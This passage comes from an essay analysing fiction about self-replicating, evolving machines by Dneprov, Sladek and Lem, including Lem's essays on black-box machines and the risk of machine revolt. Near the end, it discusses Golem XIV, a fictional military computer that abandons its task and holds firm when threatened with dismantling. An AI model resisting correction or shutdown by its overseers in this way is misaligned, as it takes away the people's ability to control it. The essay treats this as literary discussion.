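A tonne of metal makes about 220 ten-pound crabs. Starting from one crab, seven doublings give 128 and an eighth would give 256, so the tonne runs out during the eighth doubling. At three doublings a day, this takes less than three days. Seven tonnes, one for each crate of ingots, would last less than a day longer.

Cookling reckons that there are over four thousand crabs after four days, which matches eightfold growth per day (8⁴ = 4,096). Even at three kilograms each, they would contain twelve tonnes of metal, or more than one and a half tonnes per crate, and it's hard to see how sailors got such heavy crates out of a boat. He also predicts more than ten million crabs in ten days, made from thirty thousand tonnes of metal, though at the same rate they would pass ten million in eight days.

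While ingots last, the crab that builds fastest leaves the most copies, and taking metal from a neighbor is hardly worth the trouble. Once the ingots run out, other crabs are the main source of metal. The total is fixed, so building a new crab requires destroying an old one of the same weight, or several if the new one is bigger. Selection then favors crabs that can cut up others and avoid being cut up.

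In Dneprov's story, though, the shortage of metal leads to war only after Cookling removes a restraint he built into the crabs. When the heaps are gone, the crabs wander about with full batteries, bumping into each other and into the two men. Cookling then throws them four bars of cobalt, which, once inside a crab, suppresses what he calls their mutual respect. The crabs that take the cobalt attack the rest, and it passes to the crabs that defeat them and to their offspring.

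Cookling probably didn't need the cobalt, because scarcity would have removed the crabs' restraint a little later anyway. The restraint was already unreliable, as the fight over the zinc showed, and crabs had also been dismantling any neighbor that Bud kicked over or smashed. Once the ingots run out, a crab that leaves its neighbors intact can't build anything. One with faulty restraint can keep building copies as long as it can catch neighbors, and if the fault is in its body, the copies inherit it.

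### Why the large crabs win

The first winners are small crabs of a new kind, which appear during the morning of the war. They are extremely fast and can cut up two or three others at once. They have a much larger mirror and run directly on sunlight. A few big, slow crabs also appear and hold their own against the small ones.

Toward sunset the small crabs crowd onto the western shore, following the light, and slow down. Cookling sees at once that they are doomed because they have no batteries. When the shadow of the bushes covers them, they stop. The big crabs walk over without hurrying, eat them one after another, and build still bigger offspring.

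So the large crabs win because of their stored energy more than their size. In daylight a battery only adds weight. If it takes ten minutes to build a crab out of another crab's parts, about seventy generations fit into twelve hours of daylight, and the lighter crab has the advantage in all of them. Because none of those generations has lived through a night, selection cannot favor crabs that are able to survive one. If the war had started at dusk, crabs without batteries would never have become numerous. On an island with constant sun, crabs without batteries might have won, and in Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible*, published a few years later, the small machines do win.

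After that night, size is an advantage in itself. Bud watches pairs of giants back away from each other and charge, and the one that falls over is cut to pieces within moments. But the supply of metal is fixed, so larger crabs mean fewer crabs. A crab six times as tall as the first and built to the same proportions weighs 216 times as much, nearly a tonne, and takes the metal that once made 220 crabs. With so few left, chance plays a larger part and there is less variation to select from.

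Schlock Value's *Crabs Take Over the Island*, a review of another translation, points out that the story also ignores any loss of material from one crab to the next. Arc cutting burns away some metal. If each rebuilding lost five percent, half the island's stock would be gone after fourteen rounds.

### Breeding a weapon

Cookling wanted simpler, faster crabs, and he frowns when he sees the big ones, since a slow giant is useless for sabotage. His experiment is at fault, because he doesn't choose which crabs reproduce, as a pigeon breeder would, but only sets up the surroundings and lets them fight. On enemy territory, with plenty of metal in tanks and guns, the most successful crab would be the one that found metal and copied itself soonest. On the island, after the first few days, the only metal left is in other crabs, so he has bred crabs that are good at fighting each other. To get saboteurs,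 he would have had to keep landing fresh metal in places that are hard to reach and let only the first crabs to get there reproduce.

Cookling's safety measure has a similar flaw. Bud asks what will happen when the crabs finish the enemy's metal and cross the border. Cookling says a coded signal could stop them on home ground. But a crab with a faulty receiver would keep building after the others stopped, and would pass the fault on to its copies. At eightfold growth per day, and with enough metal, it would have more than sixteen million descendants after eight days. Cookling relies on copying errors to improve the weapon, and he has no way to prevent them in the receiver.

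The crabs also turn on Cookling. One night they break into the men's canned food, stored under the sea to keep it out of reach, and drive Cookling into water up to his chin. Because they ignore Bud, he concludes that they can't have evolved a hatred of people. The next day, while Cookling lies buried in hot sand to get warm, a crab taller than Bud, with a mouth half the size of its body, lifts him out by the neck. Bud climbs onto its back and realizes that the crabs are drawn to Cookling's false teeth, which are metal and show whenever he laughs. Bud smashes the crab's mirror, but as the machine fails, its electric arc strikes Cookling in the head and kills him.

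The last crab behaves as the first did, going straight for any metal it detects. When ingots lay all over the island, a mouthful of metal teeth made no difference, but now those teeth are among the last loose metal left. Bud, half dead of thirst, wakes up aboard the schooner. The captain asks whether to load the enormous machine lying on the beach, and Bud says there is no need for now. If it is the only crab left, the experiment is over, because it has nothing to build with except itself.

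An English translation of "Crabs on the Island" appeared in a magazine in June 1968, the month in which London newspapers reviewed John Sladek's comic novel *The Reproductive System*. In the novel, a failing doll company gets a government grant to find out whether a self-reproducing machine is possible and what "the military use, if any" might be, in terms quoted by the complete review's *The Reproductive System*. The plan, according to the publisher's description, Hachette's *The Reproductive System*, is for identical cells that repair themselves and create new ones. But the resulting metal boxes produce variations of themselves, eat any metal they can find and overrun Las Vegas. Johnson, in *Silicon and steel*, reads their appetite as a picture of consumer capitalism. Like the crabs, Sladek's boxes eat metal, but they don't fight each other for it. They have all of Nevada to eat, and according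 to Antick Musings' *The Reproductive System by John Sladek* (2024), a central intelligence controls them. They also obey their creator, Smilax, who hopes to inflict as much pain as possible on as many beings as possible. Once other characters take over from him, the same machines collect the world's garbage, wash its dishes and prevent war, though Antick Musings sees no reason why they should stay tame.

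## Selection for small and simple machines: Stanisław Lem's The Invincible

In Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), machines have fought each other for millions of years, and by the time people arrive, the small ones have won. Dneprov's small crabs were winning only until sunset, because they had no batteries. In Lem's novel, a design that failed in the dark would have disappeared long ago. Lem's small machines are far less intelligent than the machines they descend from, whereas Campbell's F-2 improves on F-1, and Dick's factories progress from bladed spheres to Tasso.

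The heavily armed starship *Invincible* lands on a desert planet, Regis III, to look for its sister ship, the *Condor*, which has been silent for a year. The searchers find fish in the sea but nothing alive on land, only ruined metal structures that they call cities. The *Condor*'s crew are dead, though they had food on board. Rohan, the navigator, leads most of the search under the ship's commander, Horpach.

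### Lauda's hypothesis

Dr. Lauda, one of the ship's scientists, offers an explanation that he presents as guesswork. In his account, the Lyrans, a people from another star, foresaw that their sun would explode and sent out ships. One came down on Regis III, and everyone aboard died. In a passage quoted in Bałdyga's *Bariery kontaktu z przedstawicielami życia pozaziemskiego w twórczości Stanisława Lema* (2018), the cause is perhaps a reactor explosion, and only the automata survive, highly specialized machines that can maintain themselves as conditions change. According to a review of the novel, *Machine evolution in the absence of humanity* (2024), everything that followed came from their old programming, which directed them to find resources and protect themselves, against other machines if necessary.

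Kukulak (2018) reconstructs the rest of the history in *Cztery katastrofy i dwie ewolucje*. A supernova had already killed the planet's large reptiles, and new animals had taken their place. The automata exterminated these on land, then fought among themselves for ages and left a layer of metal fragments in the ground. Some lines grew enormous. The "cities" were machines, fixed in one place and dependent on sunlight, and they died when the climate cooled.

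Two forms remain, and both live on sunlight. Metal "bushes" grow in the canyons and never move. The "flies" are tiny three-armed machines that gather into black clouds when disturbed.

Nobody in the novel has seen any of this happen, and the evidence for it is mixed. The crew take the layer of metal for the remains of an iron meteorite before they know about the flies. The fish can sense changes in electromagnetic fields, which would fit with something on land having once used such fields to attack their ancestors. But as Kukulak points out, Lem knew that some fish on Earth have the same ability. The fragments are good evidence that a great many machines perished, but they can't show that the survivors won because they used less energy.

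Lem calls the process necroevolution, meaning evolution among things that were never alive. The machines it produces make up a necrosphere, as living things make up a biosphere. Marshall had seen a century earlier that such evolution was possible.

The word "evolution" covers two sources of variation here. The first automata were intelligent, so they may have redesigned themselves on purpose, like Dick's factories. A fly can't design anything, so copying errors must have replaced deliberate redesign at some point, though Lem doesn't say when. A line of machines that loses its intelligence also loses the faster way of improving, and it can survive this loss only if its surroundings no longer require rapid changes.

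### Why the small machines could win

In *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, the foreword to the novel's 2020 edition, the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles argues that solar power decided the outcome. Smaller machines need less energy, so evolution pushed the automata toward smaller forms. This can't be the whole explanation, because a small machine also catches less light, and a million flies may use more energy than one giant. But small machines do have an advantage, because sunlight falls on a machine's surface while the parts that need energy fill its volume, so a smaller machine catches more light relative to its needs.

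A solid steel cube one meter across weighs about eight tonnes. In average Earth sunlight of 200 watts per square meter, its top face receives 200 watts, or 0.025 watts per kilogram. A steel cube one centimeter across weighs eight grams and receives 0.02 watts, or 2.5 watts per kilogram, so it has a hundred times as much energy for each gram it must move, repair and copy. A big machine can catch more light by spreading into thin sheets or branches, as a tree does, but then it is hard to move and easy to break. The two survivors on Regis III fit this rather well, since the flies are tiny and the bushes branch and stay in place.

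Small machines are also easy to replace. The metal in a one-tonne machine would make a million one-gram flies. If building them takes about the same energy, the big machine has to destroy a million flies before it falls for the two sides' losses to be equal. A single hit on its reactor or computer may disable it, whereas a swarm can keep fighting after losing half its flies. Lem returned to this arithmetic in the 1980s, when he imagined armies replacing their tanks with artificial insects.

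The Polish critic Jerzy Jarzębski, in an afterword to the novel, contrasts the crew's huge, narrowly specialized machines with the small automata, which can combine for different tasks and are so scattered that they are almost indestructible. Kukulak thinks this is a difference of emphasis. The Lyran machines also produced giants, including the cities, which did well enough on Regis III to leave ruins. The *Invincible* carries small robots that work together, so small machines need not be alien to human engineering.

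Lem's case against intelligence also rests on energy. In another passage that Bałdyga quotes, highly intelligent machines that needed a lot of energy, for instance because of their size, could not compete with less developed machines that used it more economically. On this account, intelligence is a disadvantage only in so far as it increases energy use. Suppose a brain takes 30 percent of a machine's energy, and the number of copies the machine leaves is proportional to the energy that remains. To make up for the loss, the brain must multiply the number of surviving copies by at least 1/0.7, or about 1.43. It might well do that for a machine that has to search for fuel among unfamiliar enemies. It is less likely to do so for a machine that lives on sunlight, which doesn't have to search for fuel and whose enemies are probably familiar after a few hundred thousand years.

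Hayles makes a similar point about human intelligence, which has served us well on Earth but requires a long childhood and heavy investment in each individual. On a planet with a different history, its benefits might not outweigh those demands.

### How the swarm disables its enemies

A single fly is harmless, but when the flies detect the electrical activity of an enemy, whether a running machine or a human brain, they gather and link up. Together they produce a magnetic field that keeps the cloud in the air and disables whatever it surrounds. People caught in the field lose all their memories and become as helpless as infants, which is what happened to the crew of the *Condor*.

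The weapon suits small machines because it doesn't have to break anything. A fly could never cut through armor, but any machine that moves and shoots has some kind of control system inside that the weapon can disrupt. The cloud disrupts the electronic brain of the Cyclops, the *Invincible*'s most powerful fighting vehicle, and the Cyclops comes back as a danger to its own side.

Such a field could have worked as described against the computers of 1964, because many of them stored data in tiny magnetic rings that a strong enough field would wipe. Human memory depends mainly on the connections between nerve cells, and patients in hospital scanners lie in fields of up to three tesla without losing their memories. A rapidly changing field can interrupt a person's thinking or cause a seizure, but there is no known way for it to erase everything a person has learned and leave the body healthy.

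The energy required is less of a problem. A field of one tesla stores about 400 kilojoules in each cubic meter. A million flies, each receiving 0.02 watts of sunlight and turning a fifth of it into electricity, would collect that much in 100 seconds.

Each of Lem's flies has little capacity for thought. Kukulak suggests that Lem got the idea from the transistor, which has three ends, as a fly does. Transistors combine into logic gates, and gates into circuits that can do more the larger they are, so the swarm may be a computer that assembles itself when needed. One of the ship's scientists, Dr. Sax, admires these temporary "cloud-brains" made of interchangeable parts.

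According to Hayles, later research has confirmed Lem's insight that a few simple rules can produce complex behavior in a swarm. In computer simulations of fish and birds, each animal responds only to the four or five nearest to it, and the whole group turns together. This is good evidence that a cloud of flies could move as one. Disabling a tank is harder because the cloud has to recognize what it is facing and produce a field in the right place, whereas a school of fish can scatter without knowing what is chasing it.

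When the threat has passed, the cloud-brain breaks up. Kukulak remarks that it has no time to create a culture. It also has no time to make plans, so the swarm doesn't set out to find the *Invincible* or prepare for its next attack. Such preparation would have done little for the flies' ancestors, which didn't have to conquer anything to get sunlight, and staying together to think would use energy that a scattered swarm saves. In *Majówka nawigatora Rohana, czyli o błędach Stanisława Lema* (2006), the science fiction writer Marek Oramus calls the machines' activity blind and yet rational in an animal way.

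### When simplicity pays

A machine can do without a part only if something else does that part's job. The flies on Regis III run on sunlight, so they do not need to look for fuel, and their numbers make up for their lack of armor. Sol Spiegelman's RNA molecules shrank in a similar way in the laboratory in the 1960s, as did the programs in Tom Ray's computer simulation Tierra around 1990. If the substitute fails, a machine that has lost the part is worse off than one that has kept it.

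Replicators also have a minimum complexity, which von Neumann guessed to be millions of parts. A machine the size of a fly might still have that many, since a modern computer chip fits billions of transistors into an area not much larger than a fly. But such a machine would be small without being simple, and Lem tends to treat smallness, simplicity and lack of intelligence as though they went together. The argument about sunlight supports only smallness. The argument about the brain's energy use supports having less brain, provided that the brain takes a large share of the machine's energy.

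The enemies also have to be fairly stupid. An intelligent rival that understood how the flies live could have blocked their sunlight. One of the *Invincible*'s crew proposes doing this to the bushes by exploding thermonuclear charges in the oceans. Clever machines could also have built flies of their own, and if they were as capable as Lauda supposes, it's strange that they never tried. Perhaps they did, and the flies began as some larger machine's weapon and outlived it. That would fit the evidence on the planet just as well and explain how so neat a design arose, but it would mean that an intelligent machine designed the flies and selection only preserved them.

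The small machines' success may not have come entirely from fighting. Kukulak notices that Regis III suffers two natural disasters, the supernova and the later cooling, and that in both the large forms die and smaller ones survive. Small creatures are usually numerous and live in many places, so a few are likely to survive. But a single cooling doesn't select among machines repeatedly, as a long war does. If cold and poor light killed the cities, they might have survived on a slightly warmer Regis III, alongside the flies.

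### Who builds the flies, and why they all fight

Oramus has collected the novel's technical mistakes. For example, the twenty-story ship travels two hundred kilometers sideways while balanced on its exhaust, and Rohan drinks from a stream on an alien planet. Oramus argues that such mistakes don't weaken the main theme, the evolution of the machines. He is right about these examples, because neither affects how the machines evolved. The gaps in Lem's account of how the machines reproduce are more serious.

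Hayles writes that Lem "minimally fulfills" the requirement that the automata reproduce, by supposing that they could manufacture themselves with modifications, and adds that he clearly wasn't interested in the details. Kukulak similarly concludes that Lem deliberately skimped on whatever was only background. The planet's sun is invented, its deserts resemble Mars, and its extinct animals are nearly a copy of Earth's, although in his essays Lem doubted that evolution elsewhere would repeat the course it took here. Kukulak's explanation doesn't fit the automata's reproduction well, though, since reproduction is hardly background in a story about evolution.

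It isn't clear how the flies reproduce. Each might build another, a group might build one together, or the bushes might make them. The instructions must also be stored somewhere. The review mentioned earlier describes a radically simplified group memory, left over from the original programming, that includes ways to disable different kinds of opponent. The flies must carry this memory when they are apart, or it would be lost whenever a cloud broke up. Each fly might hold all of it, which would make the flies less simple. If each holds only a fragment, a new fly needs the right one, and a swarm that loses too many flies of one sort also loses the instructions for fighting.

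Cooperation is the larger problem, and Lem doesn't raise it. Suppose that every fly copies itself and that each attack destroys one in ten of the flies taking part. A copying error then produces a shirker, a fly that stays behind when the others gather. It is just as safe afterward but takes none of the risk. If both kinds copy themselves equally fast between attacks, the ratio of shirkers to fighters grows by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, with each attack. If the first shirker is one fly in a million, its descendants make up half the swarm after about 131 attacks, which is very few over millions of years. Their share would keep growing until too few flies gathered to form a cloud.

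Competition between swarms could hold the shirkers back, because a swarm full of them would lose battles and territory to a swarm with few. This works only if the swarms stay mostly separate. Otherwise, shirkers move into the better swarms and multiply there. The flies' clouds probably mix a good deal, since they form from whatever flies are nearby and then scatter. Very accurate copying would also keep shirkers rare, but it would slow down every other change, including the ones that made the flies so successful.

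The argument would be stronger if the bushes built the flies. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder gives up very little reproduction, because the queen lays nearly all the eggs. Similarly, if flies never made copies of themselves, a fly would gain nothing by staying behind. Selection would act on the bushes instead, and a bush whose flies didn't fight would be easier to destroy. Each bush's flies would still have to defend mainly that bush, because otherwise it could stop building flies and rely on its neighbors'. Kukulak calls the bushes the swarm's symbionts, so some such division of labor at least fits the book. It would also ease von Neumann's difficulty, since a machine that doesn't have to copy itself can be simple.

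Hayles says that the flies are virtually identical and replaceable, and that only the swarm has "evolutionary survival value". This is nearly right under the bee-like arrangement, although the bushes would be the replicators. It is wrong if the flies copy themselves, because selection would then also act on each fly's chances of leaving copies, often in ways that harm the swarm.

### Leaving the planet

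After a series of failed attacks, four men are still missing and almost certainly dead, and Horpach leaves Rohan to decide whether to risk another life by looking for them. Hayles reads the scene as a contrast between the crew, who think each person is unique and need to believe that their comrades will come for them, and the swarm, whose flies are interchangeable. Rohan decides to go himself, wearing a device that hides his brain activity, and walks through the canyons unharmed because he threatens nothing. He finds some of the men dead and returns convinced that people should leave the planet alone, since "not everything everywhere is for us".

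In the afterword, Jarzębski reads this as a kind of human victory. The swarm must fight whatever provokes it, but people can stop, or, in the image that Kukulak takes from him, get up from the table. His later essay *Modele ewolucji u Lema* (Jarzębski 2006) places *The Invincible* among Lem's novels with a definite ending, usually a moral one. Darwinian evolution has no morality, and he calls morality the truly human contribution to the history of the world. He sees both tolerance and a concession in the end of *Eden*, an earlier Lem novel in which visitors also give up intervening and fly away. The same is true of the end of *The Invincible*, since the crew have tried force repeatedly and could win only by wrecking most of the planet.

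Kukulak accepts that people may win by walking away, but he gives this little weight because he thinks a fight is the only contest that matters in evolution. If the cloud forced people to fight, he argues, they would certainly lose. He reads the swarm as an illustration of an idea that Lem later gave to the fictional supercomputer Golem XIV, who argues that evolution on Earth spoiled life by making it more complex, and that a single cell is superior to a multicellular organism.

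That goes too far, because selection depends on which designs leave copies, and a design can leave copies by avoiding fights. The fish on Regis III have done so for millions of years. They flee when they sense movement on land, and the machines can't follow them into the sea. But the fish also complicate Jarzębski's reading, since they keep away from the machines without any morality. His reading is stronger on the decision not to destroy the necrosphere, which people might have managed with enough sacrifice. Even so, the crew can be generous because they have a base to return to. The Lyrans were looking for a new home because their sun was about to explode, and Rohan wonders what people would do in their place.

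## Lem's essays on technological evolution

*The Invincible* describes machines that evolve for millions of years without people. In *Summa Technologiae*, a long book of essays published the same year (1964), Lem asks whether the technology people already have also evolves, and whether anyone is in charge of it. His approach comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. According to Majewski's *Between an Animal and a Machine* (2018), Lem had worked through the field's founding book, by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, with a dictionary. Lem took the idea of homeostasis from cybernetics, meaning a system's ability to keep going by correcting for changes around it. He treats technology as a continuation of what organs do, since fur and a furnace both keep a body warm in winter.

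### Coaches, zeppelins and brontosaurs

Lem begins the comparison by describing the history of a species, and only afterward says that the description also fits machines. The species first appears small and clumsy, made mostly out of what already existed. A change in conditions lets it spread, and it splits into many specialized forms. When rivals threaten it, its main line grows gigantic and dies out, while a few relatives survive in some neglected niche.

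The first car was a carriage without a horse, and early motor vehicles were slower than horses. The car later gave rise to the bus, the fire engine and the tank. The last zeppelins and steam locomotives were enormous. When television threatened radio, manufacturers brought out pocket radios and stereo sets. Lem guesses that the car's last descendant may be a motor mower. Machines also acquire useless features, as animals do. Buyers' taste gave cars their tail fins, much as peahens' taste gave peacocks their tails.

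Technological and biological evolution can follow a similar course for different reasons. Doubling every dimension of an airship multiplies its lift by eight but its skin area by only four, so designers had good reason to build big whether or not airplanes threatened to replace airships. The dinosaur side of the analogy is even weaker. Lem compares the last zeppelins to the brontosaurs of the Cretaceous, but *Brontosaurus* lived about 150 million years ago, in the Jurassic, more than 80 million years before the great extinction.

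Lem explains the resemblance between biological and technological evolution by saying that both occur in self-organizing systems that tend toward a more stable equilibrium. This explanation is too general to show how a better car displaces a worse one. Cars don't reproduce, so drawings, skills and imitation pass on their designs. Engineers introduce variations, and buyers and armies do most of the selecting. Lem does recognize that technological evolution, at least so far, needs people.

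### What engineers can do and evolution can't

The main difference between biological and technological evolution is foresight. A biological change has to be useful immediately, to the generation that has it, and the species has to survive while it changes. Early inventors could see only a short way ahead, since they had steam engines before thermodynamics and built bridges before they could calculate the loads, but they learned from each failure what to avoid. Theory later let inventors make much larger advances at once. As Lem points out, an inventor can arrive at a dynamo by trial and error, but not at an atomic reactor.

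Engineers can also borrow ideas from any field. Gunpowder passed from guns to mining, whereas bats cannot breed with foxes, so a useful trait in one line of animals stays there. People would benefit from a rodent's constantly renewed teeth or an amphibian's ability to regrow lost parts, but humans evolved neither. (Bacteria are an exception, because they pick up genes from unrelated species.) A family tree of technology would therefore have branches that join as well as divide.

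Lem thinks living things are far ahead of human engineering. Pliers, drills and hammers each imitate one movement of the hand, while a single kind of cell has served as the building material for everything from algae to people. His last chapter, "A Lampoon of Evolution", nevertheless criticizes evolution as if it were a designer. Zylinska's *Evolution is not all that* lists the faults he finds, including that it is shortsighted, miserly, extravagant and illogical. Zylinska, who translated the book into English, also stresses that for Lem evolution had no plan and "just happened".

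One of Lem's examples is the wheel. A wheel is useless without an axle, a hub and a rim, so there is no half-wheel for selection to favor. This is a good argument about gradual change, but the parts of a wheel can be useful for something else first. In the 1970s biologists found that many bacteria swim by turning a stiff filament with a rotary motor. Some of the motor's parts closely resemble a device that other bacteria use to export proteins.

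Lem complains that every body attacks tissue from other bodies, so surgeons have to disable a patient's defenses before a transplant. These defenses evolved before there were surgeons. His best example is the mammoth. Old mammoths' tusks grew until they crossed, and the animals slowly starved. Selection could not correct this because they had already finished breeding.

Selection preserves whatever leaves enough descendants, so these are faults only to someone who cares about the individual animal. Lem compares evolution to a car designer who is content if most of the cars reach the finish line.

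### Whether anyone steers

Lem concludes that nobody planned the direction of technology, and that a civilization acts more from necessity than by choice. The change to farming took so many generations that hardly anyone could have noticed it, and no Stone Age genius thought of it and persuaded everyone else. Likewise, the discoverers of atomic energy did not set out to make the destruction of life on Earth possible.

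Lem argues that governments can change the speed of technological development, but only within limits. The United States planned to spend twenty billion dollars on landing people on the Moon around 1969, and Lem remarks that two hundred billion would not have put them there in six months. He also discusses the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's suggestion that the West industrialized because the right discoveries happened to follow one another, like a run of sixes at dice. Lem adds that such a run leads to industrialization only if a society gives its inventors enough freedom.

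Lem thinks people have some control over technology. They choose among the possibilities it offers, and he expects them to regulate it more as they learn more. But technology also changes the people who choose, including their moral views, so nobody can steer it toward a fixed goal for very long.

Majewski reads the whole book as a utopian project in which humanity replaces haphazard biological evolution with planned control of its own bodies. He argues that the project depends on a hidden assumption that people are rational. Lem's last chapter looks forward to this control over the body, although he presents it as a debate and gives the opponents good arguments. The assumption of rationality is hard to reconcile with Lem's opening chapter, where he says that man hardly ever knows what he is doing. If people don't know what they are doing with atomic energy, they probably won't know what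 they are doing when they redesign human beings.

### Machines that nobody understands

Lem believed that science would soon run short of scientists. By his figures, the number of scientists doubles every ten years, but the number of discoveries doubles only every thirty. After thirty years there are eight times as many scientists and twice as many discoveries, so each discovery takes four times as many people as before. He expected growth to slow within thirty to seventy years, and looked for machines that could take over some of the work.

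Lem considers the intelligence amplifier, an idea of the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. It would multiply intelligence as a crane multiplies its operator's strength. Lem suggests an IQ of 10,000, although a score that high has no clear meaning because IQ compares people with each other. The obstacle is that the designer has to build something cleverer than himself. Lem argues that a program written out in advance limits the machine's intelligence. Chess programs that beat their authors have since shown that this limit isn't strict, but he was right that a programmer can't write down step by step what nobody knows how to do.

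Lem proposes the black box, a device that gives suitable outputs for its inputs while its inner workings remain unknown. People use black boxes all the time. Someone who jumps over a ditch doesn't know the equations for the movement, and would gain little by working them out first. A builder doesn't have to understand the components either. Experimenters had fed powdered iron to ciliates, single-celled swimming organisms, and then influenced their movements with a magnetic field. Lem admits that nobody had a use for this, but it was a controllable system made of parts for which no engineer could have drawn plans.

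Lem is much less definite about how to obtain a useful black box. At first he rejects repeating evolution with machines, because it would take at least hundreds of thousands of years. Later in the book he returns to the idea with a plan for speeding up the process.

### Breeding theories

This plan, which Lem calls information farming, applies selection to scientific theories. Chemists would make several trillion large molecules, or carriers, that change over time in different ways. Some happen to change in parallel with a process in the outside world, such as the movements of five bodies that attract one another by gravity. A device called a sieve observes the real process and produces particles that encode its current state. Carriers that match these particles go on to the next sieve, and the rest are thrown away. The carriers left at the end have predicted the whole process correctly.

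A second generation of carriers then models the first, each of which leaves out some of the variables. Those that still predict correctly have left out only variables that don't matter, which is what Lem means by a theory. Further rounds would produce increasingly general theories. Scientists would not have to know how any of the carriers worked. Lem's rule is "that which expresses the environment most adequately survives", rather than the survival of the best adapted.

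Lem wants pieces of information to crossbreed and mutate, but in his detailed procedure the surviving carriers never copy themselves, so the farm only filters the carriers it starts with. If it starts with four trillion carriers that behave at random, and each sieve tests a yes-or-no prediction that half of them get right by luck, only one carrier remains after about 42 sieves. The filter can therefore find a good model only if something like one in four trillion carriers already is one. If the survivors refilled the container with slightly altered copies of themselves after each sieve, the farm could improve on partial successes for as long as it ran. Lem eases the problem by having scientists choose carriers that start out on the right course, which also saves him from starting evolution from scratch.

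Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, credits Lem with anticipating deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data. Lem was interested in perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, and engineers train today's networks without knowing in advance how they will work inside. But the usual training method repeatedly adjusts the connections of a single network to reduce its errors, with no population of competing copies, so it fits Lem's black box better than his idea of machine evolution. Brown also overstates Lem's confidence in writing that he was convinced machine intelligence would evolve, since Lem himself called the proposal highly hypothetical.

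In the same chapter, Lem imagines artificial seeds that carry both instructions and the means to follow them. One planted in the sand of another planet could build whatever can be made from silica. In the last chapter, he asks what would happen if a seed's instructions mutated. Evolution can withstand such errors because it relies on populations, but an engineer who wants one machine can't grow many and pick the best. Lem worries that beyond a certain complexity such errors may be unavoidable. If each instruction has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a seed with a million instructions is error-free about 37 percent of the time, and a seed with ten million only about once in 22,000. Error correction could help, and Lem notes that genes already contain spare information for the same reason engineers add it to messages.

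### No "Electronic Antichrist"

Lem hopes for machines far more intelligent than people, but he dismisses the idea that they would revolt. He writes that no intelligence amplifier will turn into an "Electronic Antichrist". He considers this fear an old myth about demons, retold in technical terms, which assumes that a thinking machine must think like a person. He also doesn't expect anyone to build artificial people, and compares the idea to the alchemists' wish to turn mercury into gold, which physicists can now do but have no reason to. If a sufficiently complex machine did develop a personality, he thinks it would be nothing like a human one. He does expect dangers from such machines, including some that nobody can yet imagine.

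This is a good argument that machines would not resent their makers or want revenge. It is a much weaker argument against conflict, since the swarm in *The Invincible* destroys people's memories without hating anyone. Lem's essays also describe in detail a machine that does harm without meaning to.

Lem starts from a proposal by Stafford Beer, a pioneer of cybernetics in industry, for a steel mill that regulates itself like a living organism. Organisms eat each other to survive, so Lem asks whether the mill should be allowed to ruin its competitors. Beer would leave such questions to a board of owners, but Lem replies that the machine makes moral decisions whenever it cuts pay or dismisses workers. To control many such machines, people might put a larger black box in charge of the whole economy. It would have to announce its plans, and a human board could veto them.

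In one of Lem's examples, this machine has to maintain the standard of living while population growth threatens it. The machine detects that births fall where people use a certain medicine against tooth decay, and it recommends the medicine. The medicine alters one gene and a popular baldness remedy alters another, and fertility falls only when the two changes combine. The board finds nothing wrong when it tests the medicine on animals, because they haven't been given the baldness remedy. The machine has detected only the correlation and has no information about the genes, so it isn't hiding anything. After a century of such policies, Lem suggests, every sixth child might grow a short tail.

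Lem concludes that people should use black boxes to study society but not to govern it. His example of a machine that regulates society depends on nobody understanding the machine, and he says that nobody can know the algorithm of a regulator this complex. He makes a weaker claim about black boxes in general, saying that designers won't know how they work mainly because they won't need to.

In the debate about redesigning the human body, Lem also describes how machines could replace people without a revolt. One side warns that if people accept a robot with a perfect crystalline brain as their successor, technology will have pushed them out of their ecological niche. That side calls this collective suicide because people would have chosen it.

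### The computer that declined to serve

Lem published the first part of *Golem XIV* in 1973 and the complete book in 1981. It consists mainly of lectures by an American military computer, with introductions by fictional people. One introduction, in a passage that Brown quotes, attributes the breakthrough in machine intelligence to an "invisible evolution of reason" shortly after 2000. A computer network breeds new machine minds as patterns of symbols, and goes through dozens of generations in about ten years without anyone building the machines in between.

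The military tries to give the computers fixed values, including the national interest and obedience to the President. Golem XIV then tells a group of experts that it has no interest in the supremacy of Pentagon doctrine or America's position in the world, and it doesn't give way when they threaten to dismantle it. This fits the *Summa*, because Golem neither obeys nor rebels. According to the fictional introduction, nearly all human motives are foreign to it. Curiosity is the only trait it shares with people, and because it doesn't care about power, humanity is in no danger.

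A program that breeds computers for strategy should favor those that plan wars well, so it is not obvious how one produced Golem, a machine with no interest in war. Lem's explanation is that Golem became intelligent enough to see that its military task made no sense. But a machine can find fault with its orders and still want something that brings it into conflict with people. Even a machine driven only by curiosity needs electricity and computing power, which people may want for themselves. The claws in "Second Variety" improve in almost every way and keep their original job, whereas the first thing Golem abandons is its job. Neither story shows what in the machines' design makes the difference.

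In its lecture on human beings, Golem states a law of evolution: the meaning of the transmitter is the transmission. The transmission is the genetic code, and the transmitter is the organism that passes it on. Golem says that the animal is there to pass on the genes, reversing the usual assumption that genes are there to make the animal. "Meaning" suggests a purpose, which evolution doesn't have, but the law doesn't need one, because selection preserves a feature of the body only if that feature helps pass on the code. Richard Dawkins made the same reversal famous in *The Selfish Gene*, three years after this lecture appeared.

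The law explains the mammoths' tusks, since nothing that happens to a mammoth after its last calf is born affects the transmission, unless the mammoth still helps its descendants. The law also applies to von Neumann's automaton, in which the chain of instructions is the transmission and the machine that copies it is the transmitter.

However, the law doesn't apply to Golem, because it leaves no copies. Golem develops by rebuilding itself, so directed redesign replaces selection once the breeding program ends. A related machine, Honest Annie, has already developed much further. Golem puts off its own next step so that people can still follow what it says, then abruptly stops speaking, and nobody finds out why. Jarzębski, whose views Zylinska reports in her introduction to Lem's *Summa*, sees a logical weakness in Lem's belief that reason can develop without constraint and leave human intelligence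 behind. The novel doesn't resolve this, since Golem's listeners can't check its claim that there are higher levels of mind.

### Lem's second thoughts

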